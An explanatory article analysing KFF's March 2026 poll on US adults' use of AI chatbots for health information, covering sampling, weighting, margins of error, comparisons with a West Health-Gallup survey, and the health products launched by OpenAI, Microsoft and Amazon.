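# The March 2026 KFF poll on Americans' use of AI for health advice

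## The poll, its publisher and the chatbots it asked about

In a poll published on 25 March, the health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used artificial intelligence (AI) tools or chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. 29% had used them for physical health and 16% for mental health. Far more people had asked a health professional (80%) or used an internet search engine (68%), while about as many had turned to social media as to AI.

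KFF calls the 32% "AI health users". The figures for physical health (29%) and mental health (16%) add up to more than 32% because many people asked about both. That group is about 13% of adults (29 + 16 − 32), allowing for rounding, so most people who asked AI about mental health also asked about physical health. If 80% of adults consulted a professional, at least 12% must have used both AI and a professional within the year (32 + 80 − 100), and the true overlap is probably much bigger. These figures don't suggest that a third of adults have replaced their doctors with AI.

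### KFF and its tracking poll

KFF is a US nonprofit that describes itself on its website as an independent source for health policy research, polling and news. It employs policy analysts and pollsters and runs a national newsroom, KFF Health News. Its initials come from an older name, the Kaiser Family Foundation, but KFF says it is not a foundation and has no affiliation with Kaiser Permanente, the big health insurer and hospital operator. The organization in its modern form dates from 1991, when Drew Altman became president. KFF doesn't sell chatbots or medical care, while much of the other evidence on how people use AI for health comes from companies that sell one or the other.

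The March figures come from the KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust, a series on where Americans get health information and how much they trust it. In a tracking poll, the pollster conducts new interviews on the same subject at intervals to follow changes in what people do and think. The March edition covered Americans' use of AI for health information and their trust in it.

KFF's researchers interviewed 1,343 adults, online and by telephone, between 24 February and 2 March 2026. They used a probability sample, drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population so that each person has a known chance of selection. The answers are self-reported, and no outside record confirms what people said they did or felt. The poll therefore counts a respondent who forgot typing a question into ChatGPT last summer as a non-user, and may count one who misremembers when it happened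 as a user.

### Chatbots, language models and search summaries

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are among the best known. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts with text.

The model is first trained to predict the next token, often a fragment of a word, in a stretch of text. It computes a probability for each possible token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. When somebody asks about a rash,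 the model generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on the question and the reply so far.

That procedure doesn't guarantee that each sentence is checked against the facts. It can produce a correct dose or an incorrect one in the same confident prose, so good writing is poor evidence that a medical statement is true. Newer chatbots can search the web and work through a problem at length before they reply, and their developers also train them specifically on health questions. This helps, but errors remain. OpenAI's product announcement *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that its newer models do better on health questions, but it also acknowledges that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and advises users to verify important information.

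A chatbot with sound medical knowledge can also give a wrong answer, because it has only the information the user supplies. Amazon explains its own health assistant with the example of a cough during flu season, where the right advice depends on whether the person has asthma, what they take for it and how past flare-ups went. Someone who doesn't mention their asthma may get advice that suits most people with a cough but not them. Access to medical records should reduce this problem, but only as far as the records are accurate. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on a patient's list after the patient has stopped taking it.

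Language models also write AI search summaries, the answers that a search engine shows above its links, and these can contain the same kinds of error. People open a chatbot on purpose, and they can describe their own case, upload a test result, and ask again if the reply makes no sense. A search summary appears whether or not the user asked for one, usually in response to a few words that give little information about the user.

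This makes the 32% harder to interpret. Someone who typed their symptoms into Google and read only the summary at the top has read AI-written health information, but if asked, they will quite likely say they used a search engine. They may not think of themselves as AI users. KFF itself notes that much of the public may be getting AI-generated health information without looking for it. Its figures on AI in general, not just for health, also suggest this, since 39% of adults said they actively use AI tools at least several times a week, while about 80% said they come across AI-generated content that often.

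Conversely, because "AI tools" is a loose phrase, a respondent who noticed that a summary came from AI might count it without ever having opened a chatbot. KFF's full findings refer to AI tools or chatbots, while the accompanying news release, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), reports the same 32% as use of chatbots. The figure is probably best read as the share of adults who knowingly used some kind of AI for health. The share who read AI-written health information is almost certainly larger, but KFF did not measure by how much.

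### Health products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon

KFF presented its findings in the context of several technology companies launching chatbots specifically for health. The dates of the poll and the launches mostly rule out reading the 32% as a measure of demand for those products.

OpenAI made the first of the three big launches on 7 January 2026, about seven weeks before KFF's interviews began. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. They could then, for example, ask how their cholesterol was trending or get a summary of recent blood tests before an appointment. OpenAI said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment and promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. At launch, the product had a waitlist, and only a small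 group of early users had access.

The company expected to open ChatGPT Health to everyone on the web and iOS "in the coming weeks", but the rollout came on 23 July and covered only adults in the United States. By then OpenAI had also changed the design, because more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with early access had taken place outside the special space. Health questions tend to come up in the middle of other things, like planning dinner. ChatGPT can now draw on a user's connected records in any conversation, and by default it asks permission first. The training promise covers the connected data and the conversations that use it. Other health questions fall under the user's general ChatGPT training setting. In November OpenAI added a link to Google's Health Connect, which lets Android users share sleep and activity data from their wearables, according to *ChatGPT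 Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026).

Microsoft announced its rival, Copilot Health, on 12 March, ten days after KFF's interviews ended. It is a walled-off part of Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to let users combine data from more than 50 wearable devices with laboratory results and records from over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers. Users would also be able to search for a doctor by specialty, location, language and insurance. This too began with a waitlist. It was free at first, though Axios' *Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool* (2026) reported that Microsoft saw it eventually becoming a paid service.

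That happened fairly soon, in effect. Microsoft's *Copilot Health* (2026), a post of 29 May, announced a preview for US adults with a Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium subscription. The preview connected to wearables through Apple Health at first, with other connections to follow. An undated support page, Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, still describes the product as a preview and lists versions for the web, Windows and iOS but not Android. It classes Copilot Health as a direct-to-consumer wellness product and notes that HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records, does not apply to most products of that kind. Users depend on Microsoft's own policies, which rule out selling their health data or training AI models on it.

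Amazon's Health AI started earlier and does more. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that it had a test version in early 2025 and was released in January 2026 to members of One Medical, Amazon's primary care business. On 10 March, eight days after KFF's interviews ended, Amazon announced it would extend the assistant to customers of its shopping website and app, according to Reuters' *Amazon launches healthcare AI assistant on its website, app* (2026). The rollout was gradual and was meant to reach all US customers.

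Like the other two, Health AI can explain laboratory results and answer questions in light of a user's records. It can also send prescription renewal requests to a One Medical clinician and connect users with one by message, by video or in person. When the wider version launched, eligible members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription program, got up to five free message consultations for more than 30 common conditions. Outside that offer, a message consultation cost $29. Amazon says conversations take place in a HIPAA-compliant environment. Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon trains its health models on patterns in what users ask, with directly identifying details removed.

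Amazon's Health AI helps people with triage, which means deciding how urgently they need care and where to get it, and Amazon sells some of that care. The company says that its clinical team tested the assistant on simulated conversations before launch, and that the assistant must at least match clinicians on safety-critical decisions before deployment. Amazon's commercial interest is a good reason to want tests by people outside the company, though it does not show that the advice favors paid visits.

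While KFF was interviewing, ChatGPT Health had a small group of early users, Health AI was open only to One Medical members, and Microsoft had not yet announced Copilot Health. Nearly all of the 32% must therefore have been using general-purpose AI tools. The same is true of the 13% of adults who told KFF they had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an AI tool. Most of them probably did so without the promises about separate storage and model training that the companies advertise for their health products. Access to those products has widened so much since March that the poll is a weak guide to how many people use them now.

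### Use, accuracy and benefit

A poll can measure how many people use AI for health advice, but not whether the answers they get are right or whether they end up better off.

KFF asked users how satisfied they were with the answers, but a person who asks what a blood test result means usually can't judge whether the reply is accurate. That takes someone who already knows what a good answer looks like. OpenAI, for example, grades its models with HealthBench, a test in which physicians write out in advance what a reply to each health question should contain.

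Even a perfect score on a test like that would not show whether anyone benefits. A chatbot might correctly tell a man with chest pain to go to an emergency department, but the advice won't help him if he decides it is overcautious and goes to bed. A woman who gets a wrong explanation of her test result might suffer only a bad night if her doctor corrects it the next morning. What people do with the advice matters as much as the advice, and so does what they would have done without it, such as calling a nurse, searching the web or waiting a week. To find out whether chatbots leave people better off, researchers have to compare people who use one with similar people who do not.

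## How KFF measured use, and who the users are

KFF's 32% is an estimate for about 270 million adults, based on interviews with 1,343 of them. Its reliability depends mostly on how KFF found those people and what it asked them.

### Sampling

KFF reached 1,019 of its respondents through the SSRS Opinion Panel, a standing group of people who take surveys for the research firm SSRS. SSRS recruits members by mailing invitations to addresses drawn at random from the US Postal Service's delivery list and by dialing random phone numbers. People can't sign up on their own. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer online. The difference matters in a poll about AI because these volunteers may well use chatbots more than others of the same age and education.

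Of the panel members, 995 answered online after an email invitation and up to three reminders, and 24 answered by phone. SSRS phones the members who don't use the internet or are reluctant to take surveys online (Sutton, Kirzinger and McPhee, 2023, *Can high-quality health policy data be collected using a probability panel sample?*). An online-only poll would leave out the adults least likely to have used a chatbot, and so would tend to overstate use.

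KFF reached the other 324 respondents by calling and texting randomly selected prepaid cell phone numbers. Prepaid customers pay for minutes or data in advance, without a long-term contract or a credit check. KFF interviewed 142 of these respondents by phone, and the other 182 took the web survey after being invited by text. KFF also sampled more heavily from the parts of the phone list where it expected to reach Black and Hispanic adults.

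KFF also samples people with prepaid phones because panels underrepresent some groups. Sutton and colleagues, of KFF and SSRS, compared the people each method reached in March 2022. Among respondents with prepaid phones, 49% had no education beyond high school, compared with 29% of panel members. The prepaid group was also 23% Black and 24% Hispanic, compared with 13% and 15% of the panel.

Weighting could in principle correct for differences like these by making each Black or Hispanic panel member count for more, but only if the panel members resemble the people who are missing. *Bridging the gap*, by Goyle and colleagues, examined this using four surveys from 2021 to 2023 that combined prepaid numbers with random postal addresses. Even after regression adjusted for age, race, education and income, people with prepaid phones were more likely in most of the surveys to be uninsured, to be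 in fair or poor health and to have no regular doctor.

A health poll that skips prepaid phones will therefore probably miss some uninsured people, and demographic weighting won't fully correct for this. Goyle and colleagues compared prepaid phone users with people sampled by address, not with panel members. But SSRS recruits many of its panel members by address, so prepaid users probably differ from them in the same way. Sampling prepaid numbers is expensive, since between 44% and 58% of those in the four surveys didn't work.

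KFF also took several smaller steps to reach people the survey would otherwise have missed. It conducted 75 interviews in Spanish, kept the survey open for a week, and paid panel members $5 or $10 and prepaid phone users $10 or $15. In its *Survey Methodology & Data Collection Standards*, KFF (2026) explains that without such steps a survey may overrepresent the most engaged or opinionated people. KFF also checked for signs of careless answers, such as failed attention questions or an implausibly fast finish, and removed one respondent who failed at least two checks.

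There is some evidence that combining a panel with prepaid phones works. In March 2022, Sutton and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to a panel sample and an address sample, each supplemented with prepaid phone numbers. In the panel version, 52% of respondents reported having had a flu shot, compared with 51% in the address version and the 49% estimated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The two versions' results were also within a percentage point of each other on COVID-19 vaccination and support for the Affordable Care Act. But the test didn't cover technology use, and panel members may differ more from other people in their use of chatbots than in their vaccinations.

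### Weighting

The people who respond still don't match the population exactly, so KFF weighted the answers. If adults under 30 made up 20% of the population but only 16% of respondents, for example, each of them would get a weight of 20/16, or 1.25, and everyone else would get 80/84, or about 0.95. To match several characteristics, pollsters usually adjust for one at a time and repeat the cycle until all of them fit.

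KFF first corrected for unequal chances of selection, including those created by its extra calls to numbers likely to reach Black and Hispanic adults. It then adjusted the sample to match the adult population on gender, age, education, race and ethnicity, region, civic engagement, frequency of internet use and political party. Most of the population figures came from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey, and the rest from a benchmarking survey that KFF ran in 2025.

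Age and race are standard variables to match on, but civic engagement is less obvious. KFF includes it because people who often volunteer or talk to their neighbors tend to be more willing to answer surveys, and it measures engagement by asking about those two activities. Matching on party should matter more for the poll's questions about drug prices and the Trump administration than for those about chatbots.

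The adjustment for internet use is probably the most useful one for a poll about AI use, because people who are online all day are easier to reach with an emailed survey and more likely to have tried a chatbot. In the weighted sample, 44% of adults use the internet almost constantly and another 44% several times a day.

Weighting changed the main result only slightly, which is somewhat reassuring. Of the 1,343 people interviewed, 458 (34%) had used AI for health, and weighting lowered this share to 32%. It also lowered the share who had used AI for physical health from 30% to 29%, and for mental health from 17% to 16%.

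### What KFF asked

KFF normally publishes a "topline" with each survey, a document listing the questions in order and the overall answers. One topline for the March survey deals mostly with prescription drugs, and in it KFF (2026) withheld questions 11 to 27 for later release. The AI questions are almost certainly among these, so this topline does not give their exact wording.

Judging by its published findings, KFF asked respondents whether, in the past year, they had sought information or advice about their physical health from various sources, including AI tools or chatbots. It also asked about their "mental health or emotional wellbeing", which is broader than mental illness and could include asking for help with stress or a breakup. In a similar question in its May 2026 poll, KFF named ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Claude as examples. If the March question did too, most people probably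 had chatbots in mind when they answered.

Other pollsters define AI more broadly. West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* lists chatbots, AI summaries in web searches, smartwatches with AI insights, nutrition apps and symptom checkers. Someone whose watch gives AI feedback on their sleep every morning counts as an AI user under that definition, but might answer either yes or no to KFF's question.

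### The margin of sampling error

KFF gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 3 percentage points for the full sample. This allows for chance in who was sampled: a different random draw of 1,343 adults would have given a slightly different figure. Pollsters calculate the margin as

margin = 1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer, n is the number of people interviewed, and D is the design effect. The square root gives the standard error, roughly how far a typical sample lands from the true figure. The 1.96 widens this to a range that would include the true figure in about 95 of 100 samples. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, notes that the margin is largest when p is 50%, and that pollsters usually quote this largest value.

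The design effect, D, mainly accounts for the precision a sample loses through weighting. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people. *MOE*, a margin-of-error calculator from the polling firm Langer Research, estimates D as the sample size times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. If all the weights are equal, D is 1. If half the sample has a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, D is 1.25, and 1,000 interviews are only as precise as 800 from a simple random sample.

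With D set to 1, the margin for the 32% is

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 1,343) = 0.025, or 2.5 points.

For the 16% who used AI for mental health, it is

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,343) = 0.020, or 2.0 points.

These are too small, since D must be above 1 in a weighted sample. KFF doesn't publish D, but its stated margins can be compared with what the formula gives at p = 50%:

| Group | People interviewed | Margin if D = 1 | KFF's margin | D that would fit |
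|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,343 | ±2.7 | ±3 | up to 1.7 |
| AI health users | 458 | ±4.6 | ±6 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Used AI for physical health | 407 | ±4.9 | ±6 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Used AI for mental health | 234 | ±6.4 | ±8 | 1.4 to 1.8 |

The last column is imprecise because KFF rounds its margins to whole points, so ±6 could be anything from 5.5 to 6.5. A single D of about 1.45 happens to reproduce all four margins and those KFF gives for party groups. Each group has its own D, so this value is only an approximation. It is plausible, though, since ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008), in a 2009 update, reports an average of 1.42 for six of the network's polls.

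With D at 1.45, the margin of error is about 3.0 points for the 32% and 2.4 points for the 16%. The poll is therefore compatible with 29% to 35% of adults using AI for health, and about 14% to 18% using it for mental health. Values near the middle of each range are more likely than those near the ends.

Only users answered KFF's questions about why they asked and what they did next, so the larger margins of error for users apply to those findings. A figure of 42% among the 234 people who asked about mental health could easily be 35% or 49% in the population.

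ABC News notes that when a pollster makes an extra effort to include people who are hard to reach, the weights become more uneven and the stated margin of error grows, even though the poll has probably improved. KFF's calls to prepaid phones are an example.

### Errors outside the margin

The poll's margin of error covers only sampling error. AAPOR says that no poll's total margin of error can be measured, because nobody can quantify the other sources of error.

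Memory is one source of error, since KFF asked people to recall a whole year. Forgetting AI use lowers the figure and misdating it probably raises the figure, but the poll can't show which effect is bigger. People also differ on what counts as AI, which could raise or lower the figure.

Nonresponse may be a more serious problem. KFF can weight its sample to match the population on age or internet use because it has good figures for those, but it didn't weight on interest in AI. If people who like trying new technology are also more willing to answer surveys, they will be overrepresented even after weighting.

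Even a small bias of this kind can matter. If AI health users were 20% more likely to take part than non-users with the same demographics, a true share of 28% would appear in the poll as 32%, because (1.2 × 0.28) / (1.2 × 0.28 + 0.72) is about 0.32. That 4-point error is larger than the margin of sampling error, and interviewing 10,000 people instead of 1,343 would not reduce it. There is no evidence that KFF's poll has a bias this large, or even in this direction, but the uncertainty is at least as wide as the range of 29% to 35%.

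### How many people, and what they asked

The US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years and Older* (2026) put the number of adults at 269.8 million on 1 July 2025. Thirty-two percent of that is about 86 million people, or roughly 78 to 94 million given the margin of sampling error. Someone who asked one question in the year counts the same as someone who asks every day.

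The poll found that 13% of adults, or about 35 million people, used AI for both physical and mental health. Subtracting them from the 29% who used it for physical health and the 16% who used it for mental health leaves 16% of adults who asked only about physical health and 3% who asked only about mental health. The published percentages are rounded, so the 13% could be a point or so higher or lower.

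KFF's respondent counts provide a check without that problem. KFF interviewed 407 people who had used AI for physical health and 234 who had used it for mental health, but only 458 who had used it for either. So 183 people (407 + 234 − 458) must have used it for both. They make up 13.6% of the unweighted sample and nearly four in five of those who had used AI for mental health.

For physical health, the most common use of AI was looking up symptoms or general information about a condition, which 27% of adults had done. Fewer had asked it to explain a medical test, lab result or diagnosis (19%), used it to understand or compare treatment options (19%), or used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care (16%).

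These are percentages of all adults. Of the 29% who used AI for physical health, about 93% looked up symptoms or general information, 66% asked about results or a diagnosis, 66% asked about treatments, and 55% asked about whether to seek care. The four figures for all adults add up to 81%, so the average user had done nearly three of the four things. Most people who try AI for their physical health seem to use it for more than looking up a disease.

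A wrong answer can do harm most directly when someone is deciding whether to seek care, because a person wrongly advised to stay home may not see a doctor in time. Based on the 16% figure, about 43 million adults had asked AI for help with this decision. The poll doesn't show how many of those questions concerned anything serious.

### Who the users are

Younger adults use AI for health more than older ones, and the difference is much bigger for mental health. Among adults aged 18 to 29, 28% had used AI for their mental health, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those 50 and older. For physical health, 36% of adults under 30 had used it, compared with 29% of all adults. Since adults under 30 make up about 20% of all adults, the rate among those 30 and older must have been about 27%. So adults under 30 were about a third more likely than older adults to ask about physical health,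 and roughly twice as likely to ask about mental health.

KFF also found that 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 12% of White adults. The two-point difference between Black and Hispanic adults is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. These three groups make up about 90% of adults. For the overall rate to be 16%, about 20% or more of the remaining tenth, who are mostly Asian, must have used AI for mental health, though the sample can have included very few of them.

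The widest gap after age was by insurance status, with 30% of uninsured people having used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured people. KFF had 1,161 insured respondents, which leaves only 182 uninsured. With a design effect of 1.45, the margin of error is about ±8 points for the 30% and a little over ±2 for the 14%. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 8 points. The 16-point gap is twice that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be anywhere from 8 to 24 points.

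KFF reports no difference by race and ethnicity or by insurance in the use of AI for physical health advice, but there may be differences too small for this poll to detect. With 182 uninsured respondents, it could easily miss a real gap of five points between insured and uninsured people.

Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, a summary of the poll by a Texas policy organization, reports that 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for physical or mental health information, compared with 31% of insured adults. That 9-point gap is about as large as its margin of error, so on its own it would be weak evidence that the uninsured use AI more. The two groups clearly differ in what they use it for. Three quarters of uninsured AI health users had asked about mental health (30 of the 40 percentage points), compared with fewer than half of insured ones (14 of the 31).

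These figures don't establish that people turn to AI for mental health because they have no insurance to pay for a therapist, though that may be true. KFF notes that younger adults and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured, so the higher use of AI among the uninsured may partly reflect their age.

Older people affect the comparison between insured and uninsured adults because nearly all Americans aged 65 and over have Medicare, the government insurance program. They make up about a quarter of the insured and almost none of the uninsured. If 8% of them use AI for mental health, the same rate as among all adults over 50, then about 16% of insured adults under 65 do, compared with 14% of all insured adults. Leaving out people 65 and over would then shrink the gap only from 16 points to 14.

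Age differences among working-age adults would explain some more of the gap, but probably not all. Even if every uninsured adult were under 30, the expected figure based on age would be only 28%, and many are older. Income, ethnicity, poor health and the lack of insurance itself could account for some of the rest. To separate these, researchers would need to compare insured and uninsured people who are otherwise similar, but the poll had only 182 uninsured respondents, and splitting them by age and ethnicity would soon leave groups of 20 or 30.

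A much bigger sample would help with that but still wouldn't show what causes what. Many Americans get their insurance through an employer, so someone who loses their job may lose their coverage and become depressed at the same time. They might have asked a chatbot about the depression even with full insurance.

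## Why people ask chatbots about health, and what they do afterwards

Among people who ask AI about their health, 65% told KFF that wanting quick or immediate information or support was a major reason for doing so. Each of the other reasons KFF listed was a major one for fewer than half. Respondents could also call a reason minor or say it was not a reason.

These are percentages of the 32% of adults who used AI for health, so readers can mistake "a fifth of users" for "a fifth of Americans." The table converts each figure to a share of all 269.8 million adults.

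| Major reason for using AI | AI health users | All adults | Adults (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted quick or immediate information or support | 65% | 21% | 56 |
| Wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider | 41% | 13% | 35 |
| Felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately | 36% | 12% | 31 |
| Got test results before being able to discuss them with a provider | 28% | 9% | 24 |
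| Could not afford the cost of seeing a provider | 19% | 6% | 16 |
| Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 18% | 6% | 16 |
| Felt the information was as reliable as a provider's | 18% | 6% | 16 |

Users could give several major reasons, and on average they gave more than two. Some of the 19% who cited cost probably also cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. KFF doesn't publish the overlap, so at least one of these two barriers was a major reason for somewhere between 19% and 37% of users, or 6% to 12% of adults.

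Younger and poorer users were much more likely to cite barriers to care as a reason for using AI. Among users under 30, 38% said that having no regular provider or appointment was a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and older. Cost was a major reason for 29% of the younger group and 12% of the older group. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost and about a quarter cited the lack of a regular provider.

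KFF doesn't say how many users under 30 it interviewed, but the number is probably about 100, which would put the margin of error on the 38% at about 11 points. The gap between 38% and 6% is far too wide to be chance, though its exact size is uncertain. Age and income are hard to separate because younger adults tend to earn less and more of them lack insurance.

Patients often see test results before a doctor has discussed them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, explains in *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* that US law penalizes health care organizations that obstruct patients' access to their electronic records. A patient may therefore open a lab report on a Friday night and have nobody to ask about it until Monday. But 19% of adults had used AI to explain a test, result or diagnosis, about twice the 9% who said that getting results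 before talking to a doctor was a major reason they used AI. Many people may therefore be asking about results that a doctor has already explained.

### The West Health-Gallup survey

The polling firm Gallup and West Health, a nonprofit that works on health care costs, asked a larger sample about their reasons for using AI for health advice. They surveyed 5,660 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel from 27 October to 22 December 2025. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 25% of adults had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), Gallup mailed paper questionnaires to members without regular internet access.

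Gallup asked people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether each of a dozen reasons applied to them. Speed was again the top reason, at 71%, tied with wanting additional information. Curiosity about what AI would say was a reason for 67%, so a good deal of this use may not reflect any pressing medical need. Forty-two percent wanted help outside normal business hours. Smaller shares turned to AI because they had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past (21%) or were too embarrassed to talk to a person (18%).

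Gallup separated people who couldn't pay for a doctor's visit (14%) from people who didn't want to pay (27%). Being unable to pay was a reason for 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

Gallup's 14% is lower than KFF's 19%, even though Gallup counted any reason and KFF counted only major ones. This is probably partly because KFF asked about the past year and Gallup about the past month, and people have more chances in a year to need a doctor they can't afford. Gallup also counted people who read AI summaries in web searches, which 55% of its recent users had done. Someone who glances at a summary is probably less likely to be thinking about the price of an appointment than someone who opens a chatbot to avoid one.

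### Before, after or instead of a doctor

In both surveys, AI seems to add to medical care more often than it replaces it. In Gallup's survey, 59% of recent users said they used AI because they prefer to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% because they prefer to do it afterwards. Users under 30 gave the first reason more often (69%) than those 65 and older (43%).

These figures don't count visits, however, because respondents could choose the answer "I prefer to research on my own before seeing a doctor" without having had an appointment that month. West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)*, a page of results from the survey, gives slightly higher figures for most of the reasons, including 62% for research beforehand and 58% for research afterwards.

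In the KFF poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Those who did not follow up about their physical health make up about 12% of all adults, or 33 million people.

Younger people were less likely to follow up with a doctor. KFF found that 21% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health and then not seen a doctor about it. Since 36% of that age group had used AI for physical health, about 58% of its users did not follow up. The figure for all adults was 12%, which implies about 10% for adults aged 30 and older, or a little over a third of the users in that age group. Younger adults are healthier on average and need fewer appointments, but they also more often said they had no provider or couldn't get an appointment, so the difference could reflect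 less need or less access.

KFF's figure for people who did not follow up combines those who had no need to with those who may have needed care. Someone who asks how long a cold usually lasts, or who wants a normal cholesterol result explained in plainer words, doesn't need a doctor. The most common use in the poll was looking up symptoms or general information, which often requires no further action. But not following up could be disastrous for someone with chest pain or a newly discovered lump.

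Following up with a doctor doesn't show that the chatbot's advice was good. The chatbot might have frightened a healthy person into an unnecessary appointment, or the person might have raised the subject at a checkup they had already scheduled. The question also covered a whole year, so a user who asked AI about 30 things and saw a doctor about one of them could truthfully say they had followed up.

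### Skipped visits

Gallup tried to measure directly whether AI replaces visits to healthcare providers. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14 percent of recent users said that at least once they did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them.

West Health's press release says that the other 84% "still saw a healthcare provider", which is almost certainly a misreading. The 84% appear to be the people who answered no, which would include anyone who had no reason to see a provider that month. A woman who asked a chatbot about protein and never considered seeing a doctor would have to answer no.

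The release also converts the 14% into about 14 million people, but 14% of its estimated 66 million users is only about 9 million. Gallup seems to have used a larger group for the skipped-visit figure. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* shows that 24% of all adults had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days, while Raynes and Maese put the figure for recent users at 59%. Both can be right only if recent users make up about 41% of adults (24/59). The same calculation gives 40% for physical symptoms (23/58) and 39% for medication side effects (18/46).

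Gallup put the question to 2,407 of its 5,660 respondents, or 43%, which also fits this. If recent users are 40% of adults, they number about 108 million, and 14% of them is about 15 million, close to the published figure. A list of specific topics that includes diet and exercise probably reminds people of uses they forget, or don't consider health care, when asked one general question. Either way, about 5% of all adults reported skipping a visit in the past month because of AI.

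That is still a lot of people, but it doesn't show whether AI reduces medical care overall. Gallup asked about visits that AI had prevented but published no matching figure for visits it had prompted. If 14% of users skipped an appointment and another 14% made an extra one, the total could stay the same. Patients might even be better off if the skipped appointments were for colds and the extra ones were for suspicious moles, though they would be worse off if it were the other way around.

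It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. KFF didn't ask. Gallup did, in effect, but it had to rely on people's guesses about themselves. An Associated Press story on the survey (PBS, 2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who consults ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections and doesn't call her doctor. She may not know what she would have done without it. The same goes for the 41% of KFF's users who wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Some of them probably wanted reassurance that they could stay home, while others wanted a reason to go.

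Gallup's questions about benefits have the same weakness. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 22% of users said AI had helped them catch a health problem earlier, and 19% that it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. Between 17% and 19% weren't sure. A patient who declines a scan and feels fine a month later may conclude that the scan was unnecessary, but it might have found a problem that wasn't causing symptoms yet. Users can better judge whether AI made them more confident in talking to a provider, and 47% said it had.

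### Satisfaction and trust

Among KFF respondents who had asked AI about physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, but only 19% were very satisfied. This satisfaction helps explain why people keep using these tools, but it is weak evidence that the responses are accurate, because most users can't check them.

In Gallup's survey, 11% of users said AI had given them information or advice they thought was unsafe, and another 20% weren't sure whether it had. The 11% figure leaves out unsafe advice that users believed, so it can't be used as an error rate.

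The two surveys' results on trust seem to conflict. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information. Raynes and Maese report that in Gallup's survey, only 33% of recent users trusted the information, including 4% who trusted it strongly, while 34% distrusted it. Much of the difference may come from Gallup letting people say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI, which 33% did. If most of that group would have picked "a fair amount" in KFF's poll, the results would be nearly the same. Gallup's users also include people who read search summaries, who didn't necessarily choose to consult AI.

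KFF found that only 18% of adults who had not used AI for physical health trusted it. Using AI may well lead people to trust it more, since someone who gets several helpful answers has some reason to think better of the tool. But the gap in trust between users and non-users could also arise without anyone changing their mind, because people who already trust AI are more willing to try it.

People who use AI for health information could be more likely to trust it than non-users even if using it never changed anyone's opinion. Suppose that, in a group of 100 adults, 33 already trust AI for health information and 67 don't. If 20 of the 33 try it, along with 9 of the 67, then 20 of the 29 users (69%) trust it, compared with 13 of the 71 non-users (18%). These are the percentages KFF found.

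Both processes probably play a part, as do other differences between the groups, such as age and how much they like new technology. The poll can't separate these explanations because KFF interviewed each respondent only once. Doing so would require following people from before they first used AI, or giving some people access at random.

### Telling true from false

In a later poll of 2,480 adults, conducted from 7 to 31 May 2026, KFF asked how confident people were that they could tell true health information from false when it came from various sources. For AI tools or chatbots, 56% were confident, including 14% who were very confident and 42% who were somewhat confident.

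More people were confident about social media (61%), family and friends (77%) and doctors or other providers (80%). Few patients can really check what a doctor tells them, so the question probably measures trust in each source as well as people's confidence in their own judgment.

KFF reports that 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Regular users may have learned to spot errors, or may have grown used to the confident tone of the replies. KFF didn't ask respondents to sort true statements from false ones, so the poll can't show whether the confident people are better at it.

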